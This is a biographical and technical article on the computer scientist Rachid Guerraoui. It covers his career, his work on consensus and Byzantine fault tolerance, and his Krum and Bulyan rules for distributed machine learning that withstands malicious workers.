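# Rachid Guerraoui: from distributed computing theory to robust machine learning at EPFL

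## Education, career and honours

Rachid Guerraoui, born in Rabat in 1967, is a Moroccan, Swiss and French computer scientist who studies how several computers can carry out one task together. He has been a professor at the École polytechnique fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) since 1999 and heads its Distributed Computing Laboratory. Most of his research concerns algorithms that keep giving correct results when some of the machines running them stop or behave incorrectly. From 2017 he and his group applied this approach to machine learning, and in 2024 he published a book on the subject, *Robust Machine Learning*, with Nirupam Gupta and Rafael Pinot.

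Guerraoui's reason for taking up machine learning lies in how engineers train large models. They spread the data over many machines, because one cannot handle it all, and average the results. A single machine that returns extreme values makes the whole result useless, as Guerraoui wrote in the Collège de France's *Algorithmes* (2018), the press kit for a lecture series he gave in Paris. This kind of failure is familiar to specialists in fault tolerance. In an interview with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2025), he called robustness the most important challenge of machine learning, which he defined as developing trustworthy models without trusting individual data sources or the machines that do the learning. That ranking is debatable, since a model trained on reliable data and machines may still turn out badly, but it explains his choice of problem.

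### The basic concepts

Ten cooks at ten restaurants of one chain make the same soup in different towns, following one recipe and reaching each other only by telephone. They form a distributed system. In computing, the members of such a system are computers, or processors inside one computer, that work on one task by exchanging messages or sharing memory.

A machine has a crash fault when it works properly up to some moment and then stops, like a cook who falls ill, goes home and stops answering the phone. His colleagues lose his help, but he tells them nothing false. A machine with a Byzantine fault may do anything at all, including sending false values chosen to do harm. A cook bribed by a competitor, for example, might tell one colleague that the soup takes 5 grams of salt and another that it takes 50. In the ACM interview, Guerraoui gave the example of a computer hacked by a malicious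 player. Malice is the worst case, but a damaged memory chip that scrambles numbers also causes a Byzantine fault, and an algorithm that withstands cleverly chosen false values will also withstand the chip's errors.

Consensus is the problem of getting machines to agree on one value even when some of them fail. A simple vote doesn't guarantee agreement. Suppose ten cooks in a restaurant chain vote on how much salt to use, and one of them has been bribed. Of the nine honest cooks, five want 5 grams and four want 6. The bribed cook tells some colleagues that he votes for 5 and others that he votes for 6, so some kitchens count six votes to four for 5 grams and the rest count a tie. A trusted head chef could decide, but the chain would then depend on one person's health, and people build distributed systems to avoid that kind of dependence.

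For machine learning, the chain does need a head office. Every evening, each cook asks a few guests what they thought of the soup and reports a small correction, perhaps a gram less salt. Head office combines the ten corrections, adjusts the recipe slightly and sends the new version to all the kitchens. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard way to train a model, also takes many small steps, each in a direction estimated from a sample of the data. The recipe corresponds to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The cooks are the workers, which compute the estimates, and head office is the parameter server, which combines them and updates the model.

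In symbols, the server holds the parameters θ at step t, receives gradient estimates g₁, …, gₙ from n workers, and computes

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ · F(g₁, …, gₙ).

A gradient points in the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, which is why the formula has a minus sign. The number γ is the step size, and F is the aggregation rule, the function the server uses to combine the workers' gradients into one update. F is usually the plain average.

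A single dishonest participant can ruin an average. If nine honest cooks ask for one gram less salt and the bribed cook asks for 1,000 grams more, the average correction is (−9 + 1,000) / 10, or 99.1 grams more, which makes the soup inedible. Byzantine machine learning is the study of training that succeeds even when some workers or data sources are Byzantine, and much of it is a search for a better F. Krum, which Guerraoui and three colleagues published in 2017, was an early candidate.

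### From Rabat to Lausanne

Guerraoui finished school in Morocco in 1984 and left for France. In 1989 he earned two master's degrees in Paris, one in computer engineering at ESIEA and one in computer science at Pierre and Marie Curie University, while holding a scholarship at the research centre of the École des Mines. He completed his doctorate in 1992 at the University of Orsay, now part of Paris-Saclay, supervised by Christian Fluhr and supported by the French atomic energy commission (CEA).

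The thesis, *Programmation répartie par objets*, dealt with distributed programming with objects. An object combines data with the operations that a program may perform on it, such as a bank account with "deposit" and "withdraw". A program that calls "withdraw" on its own computer gets an answer, but if the account is on a different computer, the call may get lost or the other machine may crash halfway through, and the caller cannot tell whether the money has moved. Questions of programming style therefore soon lead to questions of reliability, which Guerraoui's later research mostly addresses. In 1996 he also received a habilitation, the French qualification for directing research, from the University of Grenoble.

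Guerraoui came to EPFL in Lausanne as a postdoctoral researcher after his doctorate, and his Academia Europaea membership record, *Rachid Guerraoui* (2025), lists him as a lecturer there until 1998. He spent 1998 to 1999 at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Palo Alto, then returned to EPFL as an assistant professor. The membership record dates this appointment from 1998, but the academy's longer biography, also titled *Rachid Guerraoui*, gives 1999, which fits better with his year in California. He became an associate professor in 2003 and a full professor in 2007, and was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from 2005 to 2006. He has also been a visiting professor at two Paris universities and at Rennes, and held the annual computer science chair at the Collège de France in 2018–2019.

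His group at EPFL has usually had between 10 and 20 doctoral students, postdocs and interns. It was originally called the Distributed Programming Laboratory, a name EPFL still used in *Middleware 2014 and 10-Years Best Paper Award for Rachid Guerraoui* (2014), a notice about two conference prizes. By October 2018 it had been renamed the Distributed Computing Laboratory.

EPFL's staff profile, *Rachid Guerraoui*, lists 43 people who completed doctorates under him between 2000 and 2026, and seven current students. His own page, *Prof. Rachid Guerraoui*, lists former students including Dan Alistarh at the Institute of Science and Technology near Vienna, Patrick Eugster in Lugano, Petr Kouznetsov in Paris and El Mahdi El Mhamdi at the École polytechnique, along with a good number at IBM, Oracle, Meta and Microsoft. More recently, some have joined blockchain companies, whose products need thousands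 of computers around the world to maintain the same shared record. Igor Zablotchi went to Mysten Labs, Manuel Vidigueira to Chainlink Labs and Jovan Komatovic to Category Labs. All three wrote their theses on consensus, a subject closely related to blockchain work.

### Honours

Guerraoui's main honours are for distributed computing and programming. He has not yet won a major prize specifically for machine learning. The closest honour he lists is a best-paper award at the 2020 Middleware conference for FLeet, a system for federated learning (training a model across many users' devices without collecting their data in one place).

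The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) made Guerraoui a Fellow in 2012, one of 52 that year, for "contributions to the theory and practice of reliable distributed computing" (ACM, 2012). His theoretical work includes 25 papers at PODC, the ACM conference on the principles of distributed computing, which by Academia Europaea's count ties him with Nancy Lynch of MIT for the most by any author.

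Two research awards followed in 2013, and biographies disagree about the year of both. One was a Google Focused Award, which EPFL announced in *Prof. Rachid Guerraoui received a Google Focused Award* (2013) as one of only two in Europe that year, so the 2014 date in some accounts is wrong. The award funded Web-Alter-Ego, a project with Anne-Marie Kermarrec of the French institute Inria. They wanted to find a user's "alter egos" in real time across different web services. These were people with similar tastes, whose choices could help personalise what the user sees.

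The other was an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), worth up to 2.14 million euros over 60 months according to EPFL's *Guerraoui Rachid, Adversary-Oriented Computing* (2013). The grant was part of the council's 2013 call, and the project ran from June 2014 to May 2019, as GSI's *Adversary-Oriented Computing*, a library copy of the grant record, confirms.

In distributed computing, an "adversary" is an imaginary opponent who controls part of the system. Researchers use it to specify how bad a failure an algorithm must survive. A weak adversary can crash one machine, while a strong one can make several machines send messages designed to defeat the computation. Protection against the strong adversary is slow, complicated and usually unnecessary. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, describes Guerraoui's proposal to place a faster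 algorithm for milder conditions inside the one that withstands the strong adversary. Engineers can design and test the faster algorithm on its own. For example, the machines could reach agreement with one quick round of messages in ordinary conditions, and start cross-checking every report only when two of them conflict.

The project's statement of aims on CORDIS mentions the cloud, multicore processors, social networks and mobile devices, but not machine learning. According to the final report, the team explored new environments, including distributed machine learning, and had begun research on its robustness. So the turn to learning came during a grant for classical fault tolerance, and partly out of it. The project also produced a protocol for digital currencies, and in 2019 the council added a smaller grant of 150,000 euros to test the protocol's practical use, as EPFL reported in *Rachid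 Guerraoui receives ERC Proof of Concept Grant*.

In 2024 he received the Dahl-Nygaard Senior Prize, named after the two Norwegians whose language Simula introduced object-oriented programming. In *2024 winners* (2024), AITO, the association for object technology that awards the prize, cited his work on distributed programming with objects, on transactions and on software transactional memory. Transactional memory keeps processors from corrupting each other's data. The programmer marks a group of steps as a transaction, and the system makes the whole group appear to happen at a single instant. If two transactions clash, the system cancels one and restarts it. AITO singled out "opacity", a correctness condition that Guerraoui and his student Michał Kapałka introduced in 2008. It requires that even a transaction the system is about to cancel never reads half-finished data. Otherwise, such a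 transaction could divide by zero or enter an infinite loop before the system cancelled it. Guerraoui told Petersen (2024), in *Rachid Guerraoui awarded for outstanding career contributions*, that he was humbled to follow earlier laureates such as Bjarne Stroustrup, who invented the programming language C++.

"Lightweight Probabilistic Broadcast" (2001), which Guerraoui wrote with Eugster, Kouznetsov, Kermarrec and Sidath Handurukande, was one of two winners of the 2025 Jean-Claude Laprie Award, which honours papers at least ten years old that have shaped dependable computing. The paper is about spreading news through a large network by gossip, where each machine passes an item on to others that it picks at random. Earlier versions assumed reliable knowledge of everyone taking part, which is unrealistic when machines come and go. The 2001 protocol gave each machine only a partial view of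 the others. According to the award committee's citation, in DSN's *The Jean-Claude Laprie Award* (2025), the size of this view hardly affects how fast news travels, and the risk that the network splits into separate pieces falls as the network grows. The committee counted more than 800 citations of the paper and named a large storage system at CERN among its applications.

Academia Europaea elected him to its informatics section in the same year. EPFL's profile lists two doctorates from 2026 but no honour from that year. Guerraoui has been an associate editor of the *Journal of the ACM*, a leading journal of theoretical computer science, but sources differ on the dates. Academia Europaea's biography gives 2004 to 2024, while his own page gives 2010 to 2025.

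Guerraoui also received the first Luiz André Barroso Award, which is for researchers from historically underrepresented communities who have made fundamental contributions to computer science. Barroso was a Brazilian engineer who pioneered the design of the modern data centre. This is officially the 2024 award, but it was announced in spring 2025 and most lists date it to 2025. ACM (2024) cited Guerraoui's contributions to distributed computing and his work to promote computer science in Africa.

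### Teaching and work in Morocco

With El Mhamdi, then his doctoral student, Guerraoui started Wandida, a library of more than 500 short videos for undergraduates that had drawn about three million views by 2025. Zettabytes, which he began with the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang, has more than 140 videos on open problems in computer science. He helped start EPFL's Excellence in Africa programme for young faculty and graduate students, and helped create the College of Computing at Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P) in Morocco, where he heads the advisory board, according to UM6P. He has also had a leading part in Netys, a conference for African researchers who cannot easily travel to Europe or the United States because of visas and money, according to EPFL's *IC's Rachid Guerraoui Awarded the ACM Luiz André Barroso Award* (2025). Asked by ACM what had been difficult, he first mentioned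 finding people in Africa who were both influential and serious about science; he needed several attempts to meet government officials and the heads of UM6P and of OCP, Morocco's largest company. He then had to convince students and companies that a country cannot develop AI without solid teaching in computer science. The last difficulty was making the initiatives permanent, for which he credited the faculty and staff in Morocco who now run them.

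## Fault-tolerance research and the Collège de France lectures

In most of his theoretical work, Guerraoui looks for ways to make several computers, any of which may fail, behave like one computer that never fails. The usual method is state machine replication, in which several machines run the same steps of a program in the same order, so that if one stops, the others carry on.

Suppose a bank keeps an account of 100 francs on three machines, and withdrawals of 80 and 50 francs arrive at almost the same moment. A machine that handles the 80 first rejects the 50 and ends with a balance of 20, while one that handles the 50 first rejects the 80 and ends with 50. The copies stay identical only if the machines agree on which withdrawal comes first, so they need consensus.

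### The impossibility of consensus

Consensus cannot be guaranteed if even one machine may crash and messages may take any length of time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved this in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) for a very easy version of the problem. The machines only have to choose between 0 and 1, the network loses no messages, and only one machine ever has to decide, as long as no two machines decide differently. But the machines have no common clock and cannot detect that another machine has crashed.

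Agreement is difficult because a slow machine looks exactly like a crashed one. Three cooks in separate kitchens are choosing between 5 and 6 grams of salt by majority. The first has voted for 5, the second for 6, and the third hasn't called. If the third has gone home ill, cooks who wait for his vote will wait forever. But he may have voted for 5, and his message may have reached the first cook but not yet the second. The first cook would then have settled on 5, and if the second stops waiting and picks 6, they disagree.

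A cleverer voting rule doesn't help, because the proof covers every possible rule. A state of the system is called "bivalent" if both 0 and 1 are still possible outcomes. The proof has two steps.

First, at least one starting state is bivalent. If the machines' initial votes always fixed the outcome, some sets of votes would lead to 0 and others to 1. Changing one machine's vote at a time would turn a set of the first kind into one of the second, so at some point a single changed vote would flip the outcome. But that machine might crash before it sends anything. The others could not then tell the two situations apart and would decide the same in both, which is a contradiction.

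Second, the system can always stay bivalent a little longer. If every way of delivering some waiting message settled the outcome, there would be a tipping point where delivering it now leads to 0 and delivering it one step later leads to 1. If the delivery and the extra step happen at different machines, their order makes no difference, so they can't lead to different outcomes. If both happen at the same machine, that machine could pause, and the others would have to decide without it because it may have crashed. When it resumed, it could still take either path, one leading to 0 and the other to 1, although the others had already decided. That is impossible, so there is no such tipping point.

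By repeating the second step, one can deliver every message in turn and keep the system undecided forever. No machine crashes in this run, and the algorithm gets stuck only because it has to allow for a crash.

Such a run requires extraordinarily unlucky timing, and Fischer and colleagues did not conclude that consensus is hopeless in practice. They suggested making more realistic assumptions about timing, or using algorithms that finish with probability 1 instead of with certainty. They also gave an algorithm that always works if a majority of the machines are running at the start and none of those machines fails later.

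### Indulgent algorithms

Real networks deliver most messages promptly but are sometimes congested. Engineers therefore use timeouts. If a machine hasn't answered for, say, two seconds, a component called a failure detector reports that it has crashed. Sometimes the report is wrong. *Indulgent Algorithms* (Guerraoui, 2000) introduced the term "indulgent" for algorithms that tolerate such mistakes. An indulgent algorithm may be delayed, but it never gives a wrong result, however late messages arrive.

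Paxos, a consensus algorithm by Leslie Lamport, is a well-known example. It depends on one machine acting as leader. While the network is congested, several machines may each act as leader. Paxos may then stall, but it never produces two different decisions. It finishes once a single leader remains.

In *A General Characterization of Indulgence*, Guerraoui and Lynch later defined indulgence for any kind of distributed system. An algorithm is supposed to withstand certain orders in which the machines may act. It is indulgent if, at any point in a run, nothing that has happened rules out any of those orders that begins with the steps taken so far. They compared this to Murphy's law, since whatever could still go wrong remains possible. An algorithm that relies on a perfect failure detector is not indulgent, because once the detector reports that a machine has crashed, every order in which that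 machine acts again is ruled out.

The definition also shows which tasks indulgent algorithms can't solve. One is a strict form of the "commit" decision in databases, where several machines vote on whether to carry out a transaction. They may carry it out only if all vote yes, and they must carry it out if all vote yes and none fails. If one machine doesn't respond, the others can't wait forever, and they can't go ahead, because it may have voted no. So they cancel. But if it voted yes and was merely slow, they should have carried out the transaction. Guerraoui and Lynch proved that no indulgent algorithm can solve this problem, even if only one machine can fail and only before the start.

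Even where indulgence is possible, it requires more than half of the machines to keep working. A system of four machines meant to survive two crashes shows why. Machines A and B propose the value 5, and machines C and D propose 6.

If C and D have crashed, A and B must decide alone, and they decide 5, the only value they have. If A and B have crashed, C and D decide 6 for the same reason. Now suppose that nobody has crashed, but the cable between the two pairs is so slow that no message gets across for an hour. A and B receive nothing from C and D, just as if C and D had crashed, so they decide 5. Likewise, C and D decide 6. By the time the messages arrive, the two pairs have already decided different values.

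The remedy is to let a group decide only if it includes more than half of the machines. With four machines that means three, and any two groups of three share at least two members, so they can't reach different decisions. Four machines can therefore survive only one crash, and surviving two takes five machines. *The Information Structure of Indulgent Consensus* (2004), by Guerraoui and Raynal, gives the general rule that the number of crashes must stay below n/2, where n is the number of machines. An algorithm that can detect crashes reliably doesn't have this limit.

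Indulgence also slows consensus, but surprisingly little. Dutta and Guerraoui (2005), in *The inherent price of indulgence*, measured the delay in rounds, in each of which every machine sends a message to every other. If messages are always on time, consensus that survives t crashes takes t + 1 rounds in the worst case. An indulgent algorithm needs t + 2, even in runs where every message is on time. Five machines that must survive two crashes therefore need four rounds instead of three. The fastest earlier indulgent algorithm they knew of took 2t + 2 rounds, or six in this example, and they gave a new one that takes four. For a system whose messages are usually on time, one extra round seems worthwhile to prevent wrong decisions when messages are late.

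### Byzantine agreement

So far, faulty machines have only stopped sending messages. A Byzantine machine can also send false messages, including different ones to different machines. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around an enemy city, some of them traitors. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the one he gave.

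Three generals can't guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant gets the order to attack, but the second tells him the commander ordered a retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He has to attack, in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who gets the order to retreat has to retreat. So a treacherous commander can send two loyal lieutenants in opposite directions.

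Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still have two true reports and only one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same conclusion.

In general, tolerating f Byzantine machines takes at least 3f + 1 machines in total, so tolerating one takes four and tolerating two takes seven. If six generals could cope with two traitors, then three generals could each play the parts of two of the six and cope with one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same limit holds for approximate agreement, where the generals only need to attack within, say, ten minutes of each other.

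The limit disappears if the generals can sign their messages so that nobody can forge them, but only if they can also tell when a message is missing. If messages may be late without limit, even signatures don't help, for a reason much like the one behind the majority rule. As f machines may never answer, a machine can't wait for more than n − f replies. With n = 3f + 1, that is 2f + 1 replies, and two groups of that size share at least

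2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

machines. At most f of these are Byzantine, so at least one honest machine belongs to both groups, and it won't support two conflicting decisions. With only three machines and one liar, two groups of two might share nobody but the liar.

### "The Next 700 BFT Protocols"

A Byzantine fault-tolerant (BFT) protocol is a form of state machine replication that keeps working even when some machines behave arbitrarily. Guerraoui told ACM that it should give the illusion of "an immortal single machine". Such protocols are hard to get right. In *The Next 700 BFT Protocols*, Guerraoui, Knežević and colleagues (2010) found that existing ones took about 20,000 lines of difficult C++ code. They knew of only one complete correctness proof, a 35-page proof for the PBFT protocol.

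No protocol is the fastest in all conditions, so engineers are tempted to modify PBFT, even though the sensible course would be to leave it unchanged. A change that speeds up normal operation can affect the code that handles failures. Zyzzyva, a faster protocol derived from PBFT, illustrates this risk. Its designers had not fully implemented the failure-handling code, and when that code came under stress, the system stopped processing requests altogether.

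Guerraoui and his co-authors proposed building protocols from parts that each work like a complete BFT protocol as long as certain conditions hold, for instance that no machine has failed. When the conditions no longer hold, the part stops for good and gives the client a signed history of the requests so far, which the client passes to the next part. For example, the first part might complete requests 1 to 49 and stop before completing request 50. The second part then reads the history, completes request 50 and continues from there. Because only one part is active at a time and the client can't forge the history, the record stays consistent.

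The part for bad conditions can be PBFT inside a wrapper of about 600 lines. It completes a set number of requests and then hands over to a new copy of the fast part. Engineers can design, test and prove each part separately, and because the proven protocol is always available, every request eventually gets an answer. Guerraoui's later ERC project followed a similar plan.

To test the idea, the team first rebuilt Zyzzyva. Their fast part took 3,358 lines of code, compared with 14,339 for the original, and its proof took one page instead of more than four. It ran as fast as the original in normal conditions. The team warned against reading too much into the line counts, because different people had written the two programs.

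They then built a new protocol, Aliph, from three parts. When only one client is active, the client sends its request straight to all the machines and accepts the answer if all their replies match. When many clients compete, the machines form a chain. Requests enter at one end, each machine passes them to the next, and the replies leave at the other. The wrapped PBFT takes over when something fails.

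The team compared the protocols on a cluster of 17 computers. With a single client, empty messages and protection against one faulty machine, Aliph answered about 32% faster than Zyzzyva and 49% faster than PBFT. Aliph's peak throughput was about 360% higher than Zyzzyva's with 4-kilobyte requests, but only 21% higher with empty ones. In the test with empty requests, Zyzzyva was faster until there were more than 40 clients, because a chain works well only when it is full. In a test with a changing number of clients, which is closer to real use, Aliph finished in 42 seconds and Zyzzyva in 68.

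Failures slow Aliph considerably. Both of its fast parts need every machine to respond, so a single crash forces it back to PBFT. In one experiment, the team crashed one of four machines for ten seconds. When Aliph tried to return to its fast parts after every request, it became very slow. When it doubled the number of requests PBFT handled each time, it performed much better, but it took about three seconds to detect that the fourth machine was back. A malicious client can also force a switch by raising a false alarm. None of this produces wrong results, and Aliph suits settings where failures are rare. Guerraoui and colleagues won the best-paper award at the EuroSys conference for the work.

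### Opacity and gossip

Opacity is the correctness condition for transactional memory inside a single computer. Suppose one transaction moves 30 francs from account A to account B. A second transaction that reads A after the withdrawal and B before the deposit finds 30 francs missing. Opacity forbids this, even if the second transaction will later abort. In *On the Correctness of Transactional Memory* (2008), Guerraoui and Kapałka proved that in a common type of system, where transactions cannot see each other's reads, ensuring opacity can require a single operation to take a number of steps proportional to the number of shared objects. Lesani and Palsberg showed in *Proving Non-opacity* that two well-known transactional memory algorithms, DSTM and McRT, do not satisfy opacity.

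Gossip-based broadcast, the subject of the paper that won the Laprie award, reduces the number of messages sent, but a few machines may miss the news even if nothing fails. If each of 1,000 machines passes a message on to five others picked at random, the network carries at most 5,000 messages, whereas having every machine contact every other would take about a million. In *Lightweight probabilistic broadcast* (2003), Eugster, Guerraoui and colleagues set out to reduce the memory that each machine needs for its list of other members and its store of messages. The method is still taught, for example in Blanton's university course on distributed systems (Blanton, 2026).

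### The Collège de France

The Collège de France, a public institution in Paris whose lectures are free and open to everyone, created its chair in "computer science and digital sciences" with Inria in 2009. The chair is a visiting post held by a different person each year. Yann LeCun held it in 2015–2016, three years before Guerraoui, and lectured on deep learning.

Guerraoui gave his inaugural lecture on 25 October 2018 under the title "Distributed algorithms: in search of lost universality". The title refers to the universality of the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which can carry out every possible algorithm. Because whatever runs on one computer can run on another, people can study algorithms without worrying about the hardware. But the theory assumes that the machine works. In *Informatique et sciences numériques*, his summary of the year, Guerraoui (2022) called this assumption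 unreasonable for a whole set of machines. Most modern algorithms run on many machines, from the thousands of computers behind bitcoin to the processors inside a phone.

Guerraoui argued that universality is lost when computing moves from one machine to many. A network can run only some algorithms reliably and efficiently, and which ones depends on the network. Each computer in it can still calculate anything a Turing machine could, but the computers can't always act together as one such machine while some of them fail. The theory of distributed algorithms, as Guerraoui described it, seeks the exact conditions under which they can, and what remains possible when those conditions don't hold. Classical theory measures an algorithm's efficiency by how the number of steps grows with the input, whereas the theory of distributed algorithms looks mainly at how the number of messages, or of accesses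 to shared memory, grows with the number of machines.

The course that followed covered this programme in eight lectures from 26 October 2018 to 1 March 2019. Guerraoui began with what it means for a distributed algorithm to be correct. One requirement is atomicity, which means that each operation must appear to happen at a single instant, even if several machines are working at once. Another is that no machine should have to wait for a slower one. In the second lecture he showed what processors can do under these rules if they can only read and write shared memory. For example, they can keep a simple common counter or take a consistent snapshot of the whole system.

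The third lecture explained that they can't reach consensus. This also rules out a counter that gives every caller a different number, like the ticket machine in a bakery, because two processors could use it to reach consensus. Each would write down its proposal and take a ticket, and the proposal of the one with the lower number would win.

In the fourth lecture, Guerraoui showed that processors that can solve consensus can build any shared object by agreeing on each operation in turn, much as the bank's machines agree on the order of withdrawals. Consensus is therefore the condition for recovering universality. The fifth lecture extended the results from shared memory to networks, using overlapping groups of machines like the groups of three in the example with four machines. The sixth, on indulgent consensus and Paxos, covered ways around the impossibility: special processor instructions,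 networks that eventually deliver messages on time, and random choices.

The last two lectures covered systems where nobody knows in advance how many machines will take part. Guerraoui titled the final one, on bitcoin, "If blockchain is the solution, what is the problem?" In it, he compared bitcoin's method with the consensus algorithms from earlier in the course and presented alternatives that use fewer resources. In a talk at the closing symposium in April 2019, he asked whether distributed computing was facing a "new birth or swan song".

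None of the eight lectures was about machine learning, but Guerraoui discussed it in his text for the October 2018 press file. He used his example of the average that one machine can ruin to illustrate a conflict between the speed and robustness people want from a network of machines. Dividing the learning among many machines makes it faster but more fragile.

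## Krum and learning with unreliable machines

State machine replication, the usual way to make a service survive Byzantine faults, works poorly for training models. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) considered two ways to apply it in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the paper in which Guerraoui and his group introduced Krum. In the first, all the machines agree on a sample of data and each computes the update from it. Every machine repeats the same computation, so adding machines doesn't speed up training. In the second, the machines only agree on an update that one of them proposes. This saves work, but the others can't check whether the proposer computed the update from real data or made it up.

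The group therefore kept the usual setup of workers and a parameter server, and looked for a better aggregation rule. They assumed the server was reliable and noted that replication could protect it.

### Why averaging fails

The average is one of many linear rules, which multiply each gradient by a fixed nonzero weight and add up the results:

F = λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ.

A single Byzantine worker that knows the other gradients can make any such rule output any vector U. If it is worker n, it sends

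gₙ = (U − λ₁g₁ − … − λₙ₋₁gₙ₋₁) / λₙ,

and substituting this into the first formula gives F = U. For example, if six honest values add up to 6 and the attacker wants an average of −10, it sends −76, because (6 − 76) / 7 = −10. The server could stop this by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but then it would have to know which worker is the attacker.

### How Krum chooses

One obvious alternative is to pick the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one Byzantine worker but fails against two. The first sends a huge value that drags the average of all the gradients far away, and the second sends that average. The average minimizes the sum of squared distances, so the rule picks the second Byzantine worker's gradient.

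Krum, named after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire, ignores distant gradients. Suppose there are n workers, of which at most f are Byzantine. The server scores each gradient by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then updates the model using only the gradient with the lowest score. The rule requires n to exceed 2f + 2, so that each gradient has more than f neighbours and at least one of them comes from a non-Byzantine worker.

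Suppose seven workers, two of them Byzantine, train a model with a single parameter. Each gradient is then a single number, and its score depends on its three nearest neighbours. The honest workers send 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and both attackers send 100.

| Value sent | Three nearest neighbours | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 1.0 | 0.9, 1.1, 1.3 | 0.11 |
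| 1.1 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.3 | 0.09 |
| 1.3 | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 100 (each) | 100, 1.3, 1.1 | about 19,500 |

The average of all seven is about 29.3. Krum picks 1.1, close to the honest average of 0.98.

If the attackers send 100 and 17.48, the average of all seven values, the "closest to all" rule picks 17.48 because its squared distances add up to about 8,170, compared with about 10,000 for the best honest value. Krum picks 1.1 again because 1.1 still scores 0.09, while 17.48 scores about 800.

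### The guarantee and its condition

Krum may still pick a Byzantine gradient, so the proof has to show that such a gradient can't do much harm. Each honest gradient's score counts its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and leaves out f + 1 other gradients. At most f of those are Byzantine, so at least one is honest, and no Byzantine neighbour is farther away than that one. Distances between honest gradients therefore limit the honest scores. A Byzantine gradient can win only with a score no higher than the honest ones, so it too has to lie near honest gradients.

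From this, Blanchard and his co-authors derived a condition under which Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the right direction:

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖.

Here ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient, d is the number of parameters, and σ is the typical error of an honest estimate in one parameter, so the typical length of the whole error is √d · σ. The factor η depends only on the numbers of workers and attackers. For seven workers and two attackers it is √54, about 7.3, so the true gradient must be more than seven times as long as an honest worker's typical error. If the gradient is long enough, the angle α between Krum's average output and the true gradient satisfies sin α ≤ η√d·σ / ‖g‖.

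This condition is hard to meet with a large model. With a million parameters, √d is 1,000, so an error of 0.001 in each parameter gives a total error of length 1, and the true gradient must be longer than 7.3. Workers can reduce their errors by using more data per step, but halving the error takes four times as much data. Adding workers doesn't help, since η grows roughly in proportion to n if the share of attackers stays the same.

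The gradient also shrinks as training approaches a good model, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues could guarantee only that training reaches a region where the error surface is almost flat. Within that region, the noise in honest workers' gradients can conceal an attack.

### First experiments and the cost in speed

The conference version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), presented Krum as the first provably Byzantine-resilient algorithm for distributed SGD. That same year, Yudong Chen, Lili Su and Jiaming Xu independently published a provably resilient method that uses a variant of the median.

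The experiments were small simulations. The published NIPS reviews of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017) describe those in the submitted draft. The group trained models on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails. Each honest worker computed its gradient from only three examples. Krum was much less accurate than averaging when there were no attackers, but more accurate when a third of the workers were Byzantine. Another test compared errors after 500 rounds for different sample sizes. A reviewer objected that even with 100 examples per round, this would not amount to one full pass through MNIST.

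Another reviewer opposed the paper to the end. The reviewer expected averaging to remain competitive at realistic failure rates, and thought people would use Krum only if they were certain that at least a third of their machines would fail. The objection is fair if the failures are mild, such as a few machines with noisy data. But the failure rate hardly matters when workers are malicious, because one malicious worker is enough to control the average.

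Krum is slow because it discards every gradient but one. Multi-Krum, which the group proposed as an extension, averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. In 2019 they built it into AggregaThor, a system based on Google's machine-learning software TensorFlow. *Supplementary proofs*, a technical report on AggregaThor, puts Multi-Krum's speed without attackers at about √(m/n) of the speed of averaging, where n is the number of workers. With seven workers, the formula gives 85% for m = 5 and 38% for Krum, where m = 1. The server also has to compare every pair of gradients, which with 100 workers takes on the order of 100 times as much computation as averaging them.

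### Attacks that pass the distance test

A year after Krum, the group found a serious weakness in it. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) pointed out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that the distance between two gradients can be the same whether they differ slightly in every parameter or enormously in one. If two honest gradients differ by 0.001 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 1. An attacker can copy the honest average and add 1 to the entry for a single parameter. This false gradient is also at distance 1 from the honest average, but its error in that parameter is a thousand times the normal difference. Training still converges, as the proof guarantees, but possibly to a useless model.

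In a test on MNIST with 30 honest and 27 Byzantine workers, the attack lasted 50 rounds, and Krum's model was still useless 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a continuous attack by 18 of 39 workers reduced Krum's accuracy by 33%.

The group responded with Bulyan, which adds a check on each parameter. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the gradient it picks each time, until it has n − 2f gradients. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to that median. With 11 workers and two attackers, it selects seven gradients and averages three values per parameter. This excludes a huge error in one parameter, even if the rest of the gradient looks normal.

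Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to withstand f attackers, so it tolerates fewer attackers than Krum for the same number of workers. With 30 honest workers and nine attackers, a model trained with Bulyan was as accurate as one trained on the average of the honest gradients alone. Krum failed on MNIST with the same workers, but it withstood the attack and learned slowly when El Mhamdi and colleagues cut the initial step size to a fifth of its original value.

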